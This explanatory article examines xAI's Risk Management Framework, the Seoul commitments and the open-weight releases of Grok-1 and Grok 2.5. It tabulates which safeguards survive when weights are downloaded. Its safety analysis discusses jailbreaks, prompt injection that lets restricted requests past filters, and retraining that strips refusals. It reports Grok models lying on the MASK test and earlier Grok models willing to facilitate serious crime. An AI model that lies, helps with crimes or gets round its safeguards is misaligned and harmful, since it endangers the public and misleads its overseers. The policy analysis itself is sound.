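# xAI's Risk Management Framework and its open release of Grok model weights

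## Grok-1's weights and the Seoul commitments, 2024

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk launched in 2023. It develops Grok, a family of large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece), and runs a chatbot of the same name on the social network X. In March 2024 xAI published the weights of its model Grok-1 for anyone to download, and in August 2025 it did the same with Grok 2.5. Three days before the second release it issued a Risk Management Framework (RMF), a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. xAI had promised such a document in May 2024, when it joined fifteen other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments.

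xAI bought X in 2025, and in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), xAI accounted for $250 billion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation. Musk wanted the deal in order to build data centers in space, Tamsut reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). SpaceX went public in June 2026. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

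### Weights and open-weight release

A model's weights are the numbers that remain when training ends. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines them as "the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs". On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, November 2023), Musk called a trained model a "giant file of numbers" that needs very few lines of code to run, and said that most of the software work goes into curating the training data.

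Anyone with the weights file and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help and can also alter it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, with or without the training data, the code or a free license. Many people call such models "open source". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" for most of them, because the developers usually keep back the training data and the training pipeline. By Musk's account, much of the work lies in those parts.

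Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, they train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may write five more questions in the same style. In the second stage, developers train the model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and, usually, decline some requests. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. This produces a post-trained model, the kind that nearly every chatbot runs on.

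### The release of Grok-1

xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. In xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), a note of a few paragraphs, the company described a model with 314 billion parameters and released both the weights and the network architecture under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. The weights came from the end of pre-training in October 2023, so Grok-1 in this form was a base model. The download came to 318.24 gigabytes, as Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, recorded, or about one byte for each parameter.

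Grok-1 has a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary language model uses every weight to process each token (a word or a fragment of one). A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with several parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. Grok-1 has eight experts and uses two at a time, so about 25% of the weights, or some 79 billion, are active on any given token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the router may pick any expert and all eight must therefore stay loaded. Willison estimated that a user would need 320 gigabytes of graphics memory. Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, put the requirement at eight Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total. By either estimate, running Grok-1 required the hardware of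 a well-equipped laboratory.

xAI did not release the training data, and disclosed only that it consisted of "a large amount of text data". The package also lacked the live connection to X that the chatbot had, as Verdict, a British business news site, noted. In The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture-of-experts model* (2024), the German news site remarked that xAI had supplied no ethical or safety guidelines either.

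Asif and colleagues, engineers at the Vector Institute in Toronto, ran some of the first independent tests. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and gave each model five worked examples before each question. Grok-1 ran so slowly that they covered only three subjects.

| Model (total parameters) | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
|---|---|---|---|
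| Grok-1 (314 billion) | 39.63% | 41% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47 billion) | 38.5% | 46% | 51% |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 35.56% | 40% | 48% |

The team called the results "underwhelming" for a model with such hardware demands. Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, beat Grok-1 in two of three subjects with less than a sixth of the parameters. Three subjects are a small sample, and the scores are now only of historical interest. The engineers also had the models complete prompts chosen to elicit offensive text, and scored the completions for toxicity. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, close to Mixtral's 0.378 but well above GPT-4's 0.222. The engineers wondered whether xAI had intended Grok-1 to score this high, since it advertised Grok as having "a rebellious streak". The better explanation seems to be one they noted themselves, that they were testing a base model and developers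 usually leave reducing toxicity to post-training.

Musk had told Fridman that he was "generally in favor of open sourcing", perhaps after a six-month delay, and had complained that OpenAI, which he co-founded as an open-source nonprofit, now kept its models closed for profit. He sued OpenAI over this, and less than two weeks later he announced on X that xAI would open Grok. In the same exchange he wrote "OpenAI is a lie", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk to make Grok chatbot open-source, taking swipe at OpenAI*. OpenAI (2024) had already responded to the suit by publishing an old email exchange in which its chief scientist told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the work advanced, and Musk replied "Yup". *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the suit failed in May 2026 when a jury found that Musk had filed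 too late, without deciding the merits.

xAI was slow to repeat the gesture. In February 2025 Tangermann, in *Hypocrite Elon Musk Is Criticizing OpenAI for Not Open Sourcing ChatGPT*, pointed out that Grok-1 was still the only model the company had opened.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards in the service

Someone who uses a chatbot never handles the model's weights. The user's text goes to the developer's computers, where the developer can put a system prompt in front of it, with standing instructions on how to behave and what to decline. The developer can also use separate software to block some requests and filter the answers. These measures belong to the served model, meaning the model as it runs on the developer's machines behind an app or a programming interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that a developer who hosts the model can monitor use,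 limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model.

Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. Developers can post-train a model to decline to help with a weapon, even when no filter is in place. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to draw on. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that leaving this material out resists misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though it rates the available techniques as immature overall.

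A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards built into its weights. Whoever runs it writes the system prompt, if any. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends doing so, but concedes that anyone with the model can trivially switch the filter off. The developer does not see users' requests, so it cannot detect patterns of abuse or ban accounts. It also cannot take the weights back. Tse and colleagues describe the choice as one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. If the company later publishes a corrected version, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

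The safeguards that do travel are not secure either, because further training can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes without anyone intending it.

Releasing a model's weights also has benefits that hosted access cannot fully match. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the model itself, and some research into how models work needs direct access to the parameters. Organizations with sensitive data can run the model on their own premises. Tse and colleagues, who describe these benefits in detail, also observe that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Grok-1 was such a model in 2024. Musk made much the same argument to Fridman when he said that nobody could run very advanced AI on a PC in the basement, "at least not yet". Running such models becomes easier as hardware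 improves and as other people compress published weights to run on cheaper machines.

Grok-1 is the simplest case for this distinction because, as a base model, it had no refusal training to remove. The chatbot on X was xAI's configuration of Grok-1, and The Decoder reported that xAI had set it up to take "spicy questions" that most rival systems would reject. Any limits xAI did put on that chatbot were on its servers and were not part of the release, so people who downloaded Grok-1 in March 2024 received a model with neither built-in refusals nor external safeguards.

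If the release did little harm, the most likely reason is that the model was not very capable. Specialists use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and information already allow. Mixtral and Llama-2 were already free to download and performed about as well, which suggests that Grok-1 added little risk. But the Vector engineers did not test for knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking, so their figures support that conclusion only indirectly.

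### What xAI promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, two months after the Grok-1 release, the British and South Korean governments announced at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists xAI among them, along with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. In the same press release, Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, welcomed the commitments as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

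The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain most of the substance.

1. The companies undertake to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment. They should consider what a model can do, the context in which they deploy it, and how well their mitigations work against foreseeable use and misuse.
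2. They will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and will monitor how close a model is to crossing one. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
3. They will state how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds. The examples given are changes to a system's behavior and strong security for "unreleased model weights".
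4. They will set out in advance what they intend to do if a model reaches a threshold. They may go on developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the line. In the extreme case, where no mitigation suffices, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In the remaining commitments, the companies agreed to keep improving their methods, assign responsibilities and resources internally, report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in assessing risk. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company also had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

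The text contains no separate rule for open-weight release. It was clearly written with the practice in mind, since it twice limits the duty to secure weights to those that are "unreleased", and a company cannot secure weights it has already published. Two signatories also praised openness in the government's press release, so they cannot have read the commitments as a ban on open release. Nick Clegg of Meta promoted Llama 3 as an open-source model, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

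The commitments still cover published weights. Publishing weights is a way of deploying a model on any ordinary reading, although the text never defines "deployment". The companies promised to weigh the context of deployment and the effectiveness of their mitigations, and they could define thresholds by "deployment contexts". A company that takes the fourth paragraph seriously would therefore have to ask whether the risk stays below its threshold without filters, monitoring or account bans. The commitments do not spell out that step, so each company had to work it out in its own framework.

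The commitments also cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Grok-1 came out before the commitments existed and, on the Vector results, fell short of the best open models of its day. A company that opens its models only after a delay, as Musk had proposed, could argue that each one is no longer frontier AI by the time it becomes public. But it is at least as natural to read the commitments as covering such releases, since the first paragraph commits companies to assessing risks across a model's whole life cycle, which includes publication.

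The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, though some press reports place it in February 2025, probably because the UK government updated its web page for the commitments that month. The page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was first published on 21 May 2024, and the update on 7 February 2025 only added signatories. Days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) named the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai. xAI had signed at the start, so it had almost nine months to prepare its framework. It published a draft in February 2025 and the RMF itself on 20 August.

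## The framework from the February 2025 draft to the August 2025 version

xAI published a first draft of its framework on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. In its eight pages xAI covered only "future AI systems not currently in development", so any Grok model that the company was already offering or training fell outside it. xAI promised an updated version within three months. A second draft, dated 20 February, repeats the promise and differs from the first in one point of substance. Both drafts provide for extra safeguards when a request could contribute to mass violence. In the second, xAI allowed Grok to answer such a request if the information is already easy to find, for example through an internet search.

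### The draft's example thresholds

The most specific part of the draft is a table of six tests of knowledge or skill that could help someone make biological weapons or break into computer systems. xAI gave each test a threshold in the form "X% (e.g. 15%)" and left the real numbers to a future version. It put a reference score from human experts or existing models next to each threshold. The table below adds scores for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, from the company's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a report of safety test results.

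| Test | Subject | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical virology lab problems | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists), 35.4% (best model, January 2025) | 60% (text-only questions) |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing altered lab protocols | 50% | 79% (human experts) | No score published |
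| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a lab protocol | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) | 47% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 35% (best model, 2024) | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous hacking knowledge | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |

All six example thresholds lie below the reference scores, and by xAI's own figures existing models had already passed four of them. If the thresholds were limits on a model's knowledge, they would have kept xAI from releasing anything close to the leading models of the day. xAI may instead have meant to run the tests with its safeguards on, so that a model would get no credit for a hazardous question it declined to answer. The wording suggests this, because xAI used the thresholds to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. But the draft does not specify whether the safeguards would be on, as the AI Lab Watch blog observed in *xAI's new safety framework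 is dreadful* (2025). Grok 4 exceeds all five example thresholds for which xAI published a score. xAI removed the safeguards for those tests, so the scores measure the model's knowledge and do not show whether the service would have met the draft's standard.

The draft also covers loss of control, the risk that an AI system escapes or resists the people who run it. xAI suggested that a model should lie in fewer than 50% of cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. It also suggested limits on a model's preferences, which researchers can estimate by asking the model to choose among many outcomes. For instance, a model should not tend to favor outcomes in which AI systems gain power by coercion. xAI conceded that its plans in this area were "not yet fully developed".

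### The missed deadline

xAI's three-month deadline passed on 10 May, or on 20 May counting from the second draft, and xAI had published no update. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, had already listed xAI among the majority of Seoul signatories that had not fulfilled every part of their pledge, in a press release of 19 February (The Midas Project, 2025). Gallagher later wrote in the group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the draft "largely consisted of placeholders" and that the fuller version came six months late. That figure counts from the Seoul deadline in February. The August version came about three months later than xAI itself had promised.

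xAI released Grok 4 during the gap. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recounted, the company published no system card, the safety report that leading developers usually issue with a new model. Hendrycks, the xAI adviser, replied that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but gave no results. Shortly after the release, Grok 4 turned out to be searching for Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions. xAI changed the model's prompts and posted the changes publicly. Standing instructions of this kind became one of the main safeguards in the August document.

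### Misuse safeguards in the August version

On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) issued the Risk Management Framework, no longer labelled a draft, along with the Grok 4 model card. This version drops the exemption for existing models and covers "AI models such as Grok". Much of the text now describes current practice instead of plans. For example, it describes xAI's models as applying heightened safeguards, which the draft said xAI planned to apply.

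The two categories of risk remain malicious use and loss of control. Because exact scenarios are hard to predict, xAI tests for behaviors that make such scenarios more or less likely, and sorts the behaviors into three groups. Abuse potential covers weaknesses such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Concerning propensities include a tendency to deceive. Dual-use capabilities are skills, such as hacking, that can be used for good or harm. In December, xAI (2025) kept this scheme in the RMF's successor, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (FAIF).

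For malicious use, xAI concentrates on "catastrophic malicious use events", which cause more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Heightened safeguards apply when a request poses a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of such an event. The drafts use the same definition, but xAI has since widened the exception for trusted users. In the drafts, these were people such as outside safety auditors. They now also include large business customers under contract.

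The basic safeguard is a refusal policy, under which models decline requests that show a clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. xAI lists three means of enforcing this policy and the stricter limits on weapons:

- safety training in declining harmful requests;
- the system prompt, which repeats the refusal policy as a high-priority instruction;
- filters for material on weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, applied to requests or answers.

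In February, the list included "circuit breakers" instead of a system prompt. This technique interrupts the internal patterns in a model that lead to hazardous output. xAI dropped it in August without explanation.

It is hard to tell how much the training achieves by itself. xAI wrote that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests", even without training data specific to safety. But in the model card from the same day, xAI reported that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity", and credited the system prompt with greatly reducing harmful answers from Grok 4. The model card seems more informative because it describes how particular models behaved.

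The framework covers biology and chemistry in the most detail. xAI identified five steps toward a weapon where its models should not give detailed information or substantial help: planning, circumvention, materials, theory and methods. It chose them with specialists from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST, the research institute RAND and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Filters monitor conversations for these topics and return a short refusal when they find a match. xAI kept the approach narrow so that most ordinary biology questions get through.

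xAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that its models have probably not seen secret nuclear information and that governments tightly control the materials. It did not test Grok 4 in this area.

For hacking, xAI relies only on its basic refusal policy. It cites independent tests in which its models fell short of a human professional at attacks that chain many exploits together, and says it is still looking for critical steps like those in biology. Readers cannot check the tests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the model card first named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester, and that xAI removed the name within two days without announcing the change.

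### The answer-rate criterion

The August version sets two numerical conditions for deploying a system, which xAI calls "risk acceptance criteria". Neither comes from the draft's table of six tests. The August version still lists five of those tests, all but ProtocolQA, as ways to measure capability, but sets no thresholds for them.

Under the first criterion, a system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI wrote the questions with SecureBio and mixed them with harmless ones, presumably to check whether the safeguards block too much. The set is internal, and xAI has not disclosed its size. Unlike the draft's thresholds for biology, this criterion measures whether the system withholds dangerous information, so a model with extensive knowledge of viruses can still pass.

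*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI does not say whether the rate includes jailbreak attempts. This matters a lot because someone who is refused an answer can rephrase the question. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts would produce an answer about 40% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, and the average would be irrelevant if a single jailbreak worked every time.

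The Grok 4 card contains no result for this criterion. It reports that Grok 4 answered almost none of a larger set of harmful requests, even with jailbreaks, but xAI wrote those requests to show clear criminal intent, which a restricted question about virology might not show. The nearest later evidence is in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, which gives the share of restricted requests that the input filter missed. The filter missed 3% of biology requests and 0% of chemistry requests. These shares rose to 20% and 12% when the requests included a prompt injection, text meant to hijack the system's instructions. They are not answer rates, because a model may still decline a request that its filter lets through, but they suggest that whether a system passes could depend on which kind of request xAI counts.

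### The MASK criterion

The second criterion concerns loss of control. A system must have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a figure the draft gave only as an example. xAI dropped the draft's limits on preferences. It added a test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, but set no threshold for it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which Hendrycks co-authored, is designed to measure lying separately from ignorance. A model lies only if it contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. If it states a falsehood because it has the facts wrong, it is inaccurate. The test has 1,000 public examples and 500 held back, and scores each in three steps.

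1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. In one example, the system prompt makes it a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.
2. The testers put the same matter to the model neutrally, three times, to find out what it believes. For yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. If the answers do not agree, they record that the model has no belief.
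3. A second language model reduces each response to a definite claim, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. A mismatch counts as a lie.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all examples that are scored as lies. Evasive answers and cases with no belief count in the total but not as lies, so a model can lower its rate by evading questions as well as by answering them honestly. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic scoring on 86.4% of them.

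A limit of 50% is loose by the standards of the field. Of ten models whose rates the paper lists, eight were already below 50%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate at 26.6%. Grok 2, at 63%, was one of the two that would have failed. The test's relevance to loss of control is also somewhat doubtful, since it mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. A model pursuing its own goals might behave quite differently.

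Grok 4 met the criterion with a rate of 43%. xAI ran the test with a system prompt telling the model to be honest. It reported that the prompt lowers the rate but did not publish the rate without it. Ren and colleagues had tried a similar instruction on two small Llama 2 models and raised their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%. Grok 4 is far more capable and may respond differently, but it passed by only seven percentage points, so an effect as large as the one in the Llama 2 models could decide the result.

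### Security and emergencies

In the February draft, xAI said it intended to adopt security standards that would keep Grok from being stolen by "a motivated non-state actor", such as a criminal group. In August, xAI stated that it "has implemented" such standards for its "critical model information", but it offered no audit or test results. It also described measures against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one to reproduce its abilities cheaply. The stated aim is to prevent "unauthorized proliferation of advanced AI systems". This passage does not restrict xAI from publishing its own model weights, because that release would be authorized.

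The emergency plan, by contrast, became less firm. Under the February draft, if xAI learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement, revoke the accounts involved, temporarily shut down a system whose continued running made a catastrophe materially more likely, and review the event afterward. In the August version, xAI "may" take each of these steps. The draft had also proposed a named person responsible for each of three areas (weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control), while the August version refers only to "risk owners" in general.

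xAI also dropped two promises about testing from the August version. In the February draft, it had said that it intended to run its benchmarks before public deployment and that it would have internal and outside teams attack Grok's safeguards. In August, xAI did say that it continually evaluates how well its models resist attacks.

### The deployment clauses

Both versions end with a section on deployment decisions, which xAI revised for the August version. In both, the section begins with tiered availability. xAI may reserve a model's full functionality for trusted parties, partners and government agencies, and may offer different features to consumers on a mobile app than to businesses.

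The draft then sets a rule that safeguards are "adequate only if" Grok's benchmark performance is "within stated thresholds". Because xAI also said it intended to build in adequate safeguards before general release, this came close to making the thresholds a condition of that release. How strict the condition would be depended on the numbers, which xAI had yet to choose.

By August xAI had chosen two numbers and replaced the rule with a statement that it would "balance various factors". xAI added that the necessity and extent of certain safeguards "may depend on" how a model performs on relevant benchmarks, so benchmark results are now one consideration among several. The two risk acceptance criteria earlier in the document are worded more strictly, as conditions for deploying a system. xAI does not say which passage applies if a model fails a criterion but the other factors favor release.

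Both versions then make an exception for cases where the expected benefits of a particular "type of release" may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. The example is a model that poses a high risk of some forms of malicious hacking but would help defenders more than attackers. The February draft says such a model might be "beneficial to release overall", which could include release to everyone. The August version says it might be beneficial to release to "certain trusted parties". This makes the example more cautious, because a company can limit its customers to defenders but has no such control over who downloads a public file. However, the change affects only the example, and the general exception still applies to any type of release.

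The most obvious release that such an exception might cover is the publication of a model's weights, but the words "weights", "open-weight" and "open source" appear in neither the drafts nor the August version. xAI had published Grok-1's weights eleven months before the first draft, so it is unlikely to have overlooked the practice. In the opening lines of both versions, xAI promises an approach to the "development, deployment, and release" of models, which on a plain reading includes publishing weights. But it set no separate threshold for published weights, required no additional test before publishing them, and did not say whether a model must meet the two criteria without a system prompt or filters.

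## The Grok 2.5 weights and how the framework's safeguards apply to them

Musk announced the release of Grok 2.5 on X on 23 August 2025, calling it "our best model last year" (quoted in Çıtak, 2025, *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*). LatestLY's *Elon Musk-Run xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5 Model* (2025) gives the date as 24 August, probably because it was already the next day in India, where the outlet is based.

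xAI put the files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in a repository named grok-2. On the repository's page, xAI's *Grok 2*, the company calls the model Grok 2 and describes it as "trained and used at xAI in 2024". The name Grok 2.5 comes from Musk's post. xAI ran more than one version of Grok 2 and has not specified which one it published.

The download is 42 files totaling about 500 gigabytes. Like Grok-1, the model is a mixture of eight experts, with 268 billion parameters in total according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. The files therefore use roughly two bytes per parameter. Following xAI's instructions compresses the weights to one byte each when the model starts, leaving about 34 gigabytes for each of eight graphics processors. This explains why xAI asks for more than 40 gigabytes of memory on each processor.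 The total memory, a little over 320 gigabytes, is close to Willison's estimate for Grok-1.

Few individuals own such a machine. One commenter in *xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, wrote that "open-source" meant little when the hardware was so expensive. By August 2026 other developers had posted ten compressed versions and seven retrained ones, and Hugging Face counted 7,813 downloads of the original in a month. None of the commercial hosts that work with Hugging Face offered the model, so most users would have had to buy or rent the hardware.

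Unlike Grok-1, Grok 2.5 is a post-trained model, so it may have learned to decline some requests. xAI published nothing showing how often it does. The repository page explains how to download and run the model and names the license, but contains no safety evaluation. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026), an entry in a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, describes the page as providing "only usage information" and finds no training data, training code or paper.

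There was no earlier safety report either. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the Grok 4 model card of 20 August was xAI's first. The nearest thing to a safety finding on Grok 2.5 is xAI's remark in that card that earlier generations would help with serious crimes and were easy to hijack with injected instructions. xAI did not name the models, but Grok 2.5 is two generations older than Grok 4.

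### The license

xAI released Grok 2.5 under its own revocable license, whereas Grok-1 had used the irrevocable Apache 2.0 license. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported that research and non-commercial use were free and that commercial users had to follow xAI's guidelines. Anyone who redistributed the model had to display "Powered by xAI". Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) concluded that the license met no definition of open source. It suggested the label "source-available" and reported that other observers preferred "open weights".

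The license also forbids using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose AI models. The original version, as quoted by a commenter on Tildes, made an exception for "fine-tuning of Grok 2". xAI (2025) revised the text on 4 November 2025, and the exception now covers fine-tuning of "xAI Materials". xAI also renamed the license from the Grok 2 Community License Agreement to the xAI Community License Agreement. It presumably wanted a text it could reuse for later models.

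One clause of the revised version bans using outputs to train competing models, but another states that the agreement places no restrictions on any use of outputs. A company that trained a model on text from Grok 2.5 could cite the second clause in its defense.

The license relies on xAI's acceptable-use policy to restrict misuse. The version in effect from 2 January 2025 (xAI, 2025) prohibits, among other things, hacking, developing biological or chemical weapons, and circumventing safeguards without xAI's permission. xAI wrote the policy for users of its "Service", and the penalty is action against the user's account, up to termination, but downloading the weights does not require an xAI account.

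The license also makes users "responsible for implementing appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". This is reasonable for a business building a customer service tool, but it relies on users with bad intentions to install the filters that should stop them.

A license like this can restrain companies. A firm that sells a product built on Grok 2.5 can be identified and has assets to lose, and xAI could withdraw its permission or sue it in Tarrant County, Texas, where the license places all disputes. xAI could also ask websites to take down copies posted in breach of the terms.

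The license does very little to restrain an anonymous downloader. If xAI revokes it, the user must stop using the model and delete every copy, but xAI cannot check whether this has happened on a private machine and may not know that the user exists. Copies also circulate outside xAI's repository. One Hugging Face user has posted a duplicate that requires visitors to share contact information first, so any record of who downloaded that copy would go to that user, not xAI. A breach of contract is also trivial compared with the long prison sentence that someone preparing a chemical attack already risks.

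### Eight safeguards in a downloaded copy

In the RMF, xAI described its defense against misuse as "redundant layers of safeguards", so that one layer can catch what another misses. The table below shows what the RMF's main safeguards do in xAI's own service and what is left of them when someone runs Grok 2.5 on another computer.

| Safeguard in the RMF | In xAI's service | In a downloaded copy of Grok 2.5 |
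|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Remains, but the user can weaken it with further training |
| System prompt | xAI repeats its refusal policy before the user's text | Absent unless the user writes one |
| Filters | Separate software blocks requests or answers about weapons | Absent unless the user installs some |
| Monitoring | xAI watches public use on X and responds to problems | xAI sees nothing |
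| Tiered availability | xAI can keep some functions for trusted parties | Every user has the whole model |
| Account revocation | xAI can cut off a user involved in an imminent threat | The user needs no account |
| Shutdown | xAI can take a dangerous system offline | xAI can delete its repository but not other people's copies |
| Protection from theft | xAI secures its model files against criminals | Pointless, because the files are public |

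Refusal training is the only one of the framework's safeguards that is part of the weights, and its strength in Grok 2.5 is unknown. If Grok 2.5 had the natural tendency to refuse that xAI described in the RMF, a downloaded copy has some protection against a casual user who asks for something dangerous. That tendency would not stop a user with the skill to retrain the model. The license allows modification in general, and although the acceptable-use policy forbids circumventing safeguards, xAI would have no way of noticing if someone did.

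A well-meaning user of Grok 2.5, such as a business, can restore some of the missing protection by copying the refusal policy from the system prompts that xAI publishes for its consumer products. The policy might help less than it did with Grok 4, because xAI attributed much of its effect in the Grok 4 card to the model's reasoning about the policy before answering, and Grok 2.5 predates xAI's reasoning models.

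The filters are the most serious loss because xAI's strictest limits, those on biology and chemistry, depend on them. xAI still relied on them heavily in 2026. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, credits the input filter with refusing almost all direct requests on restricted topics. It also reports that the model went along with 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a test that gives harmful assignments to a model with access to tools. xAI mentioned real-time safety monitoring as a possible remedy, but this also works only on its own servers.

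Monitoring has limits even on xAI's own service. xAI acknowledged in the RMF that most people use AI in private, which makes it harder for outsiders to report problems. It presented Grok's public conversations on X as a partial answer, but conversations with a copy of Grok 2.5 on a private machine leave no such public record.

The RMF's measures against distillation similarly lose their purpose. In the service, xAI can detect and block customers who collect large numbers of answers to train a rival model. The owner of a downloaded copy can generate as many answers as the hardware allows, and the only barrier to using them to train other models is the license, which forbids it.

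### What the Grok 4 figures leave out

xAI has not released the weights of Grok 4, which it offers only through its apps and programming interface. The Grok 4 card is still useful here because it is the first document in which xAI measured how its safeguards perform. Ideally it would give two answer rates for harmful requests, one with the system prompt and one without. The difference would show how much protection a model loses when someone runs it outside the service.

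xAI gave only the first. With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered 0% of several thousand harmful requests, rounded to the nearest percent, and no more than 1% when testers added a jailbreak. xAI wrote that putting the refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" the response rate and lets the model refuse "far more" harmful requests. It published no figure for the model without the prompt. That rate could have been 5% or 50%, and nothing in the card narrows the range.

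xAI tested jailbreaks in the user's message and in the system prompt. It tested system-prompt jailbreaks only on the API, where developers can write their own system prompt, because the web app does not let users do so. Anyone who downloads a model can also write the system prompt, and can leave out xAI's instructions altogether.

A determined person who downloads a model's weights could remove its safeguards, as xAI did with Grok 4 to test it for hazardous knowledge. xAI called the capabilities it found in those tests a large step up from prior models. That is some reason to think Grok 2.5 has less hazardous knowledge, but xAI has published no comparable scores for it.

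### Grok 2.5 and the two acceptance criteria

The RMF's first numerical condition is an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions. Outsiders cannot check whether Grok 2.5 meets it, because xAI has released neither the questions nor a result for this model, with or without filters.

The second condition is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. Ren and colleagues measured 63.0% for Grok 2, thirteen percentage points over the limit and the highest of any model in their paper. The model was explicitly honest in 14.2% of cases, and in the remaining 22.8% it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. When the researchers ran each prompt ten times, it lied at least once on 71.2% of the prompts.

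These results may not describe exactly the model that xAI released. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues identify the version they tested as grok-2-1212, a label that appears to stand for 12 December 2024. That date would fit Musk's description of Grok 2.5 as xAI's best model of 2024, so the two are probably the same, but xAI has not said which version it published. An earlier version could have scored higher or lower.

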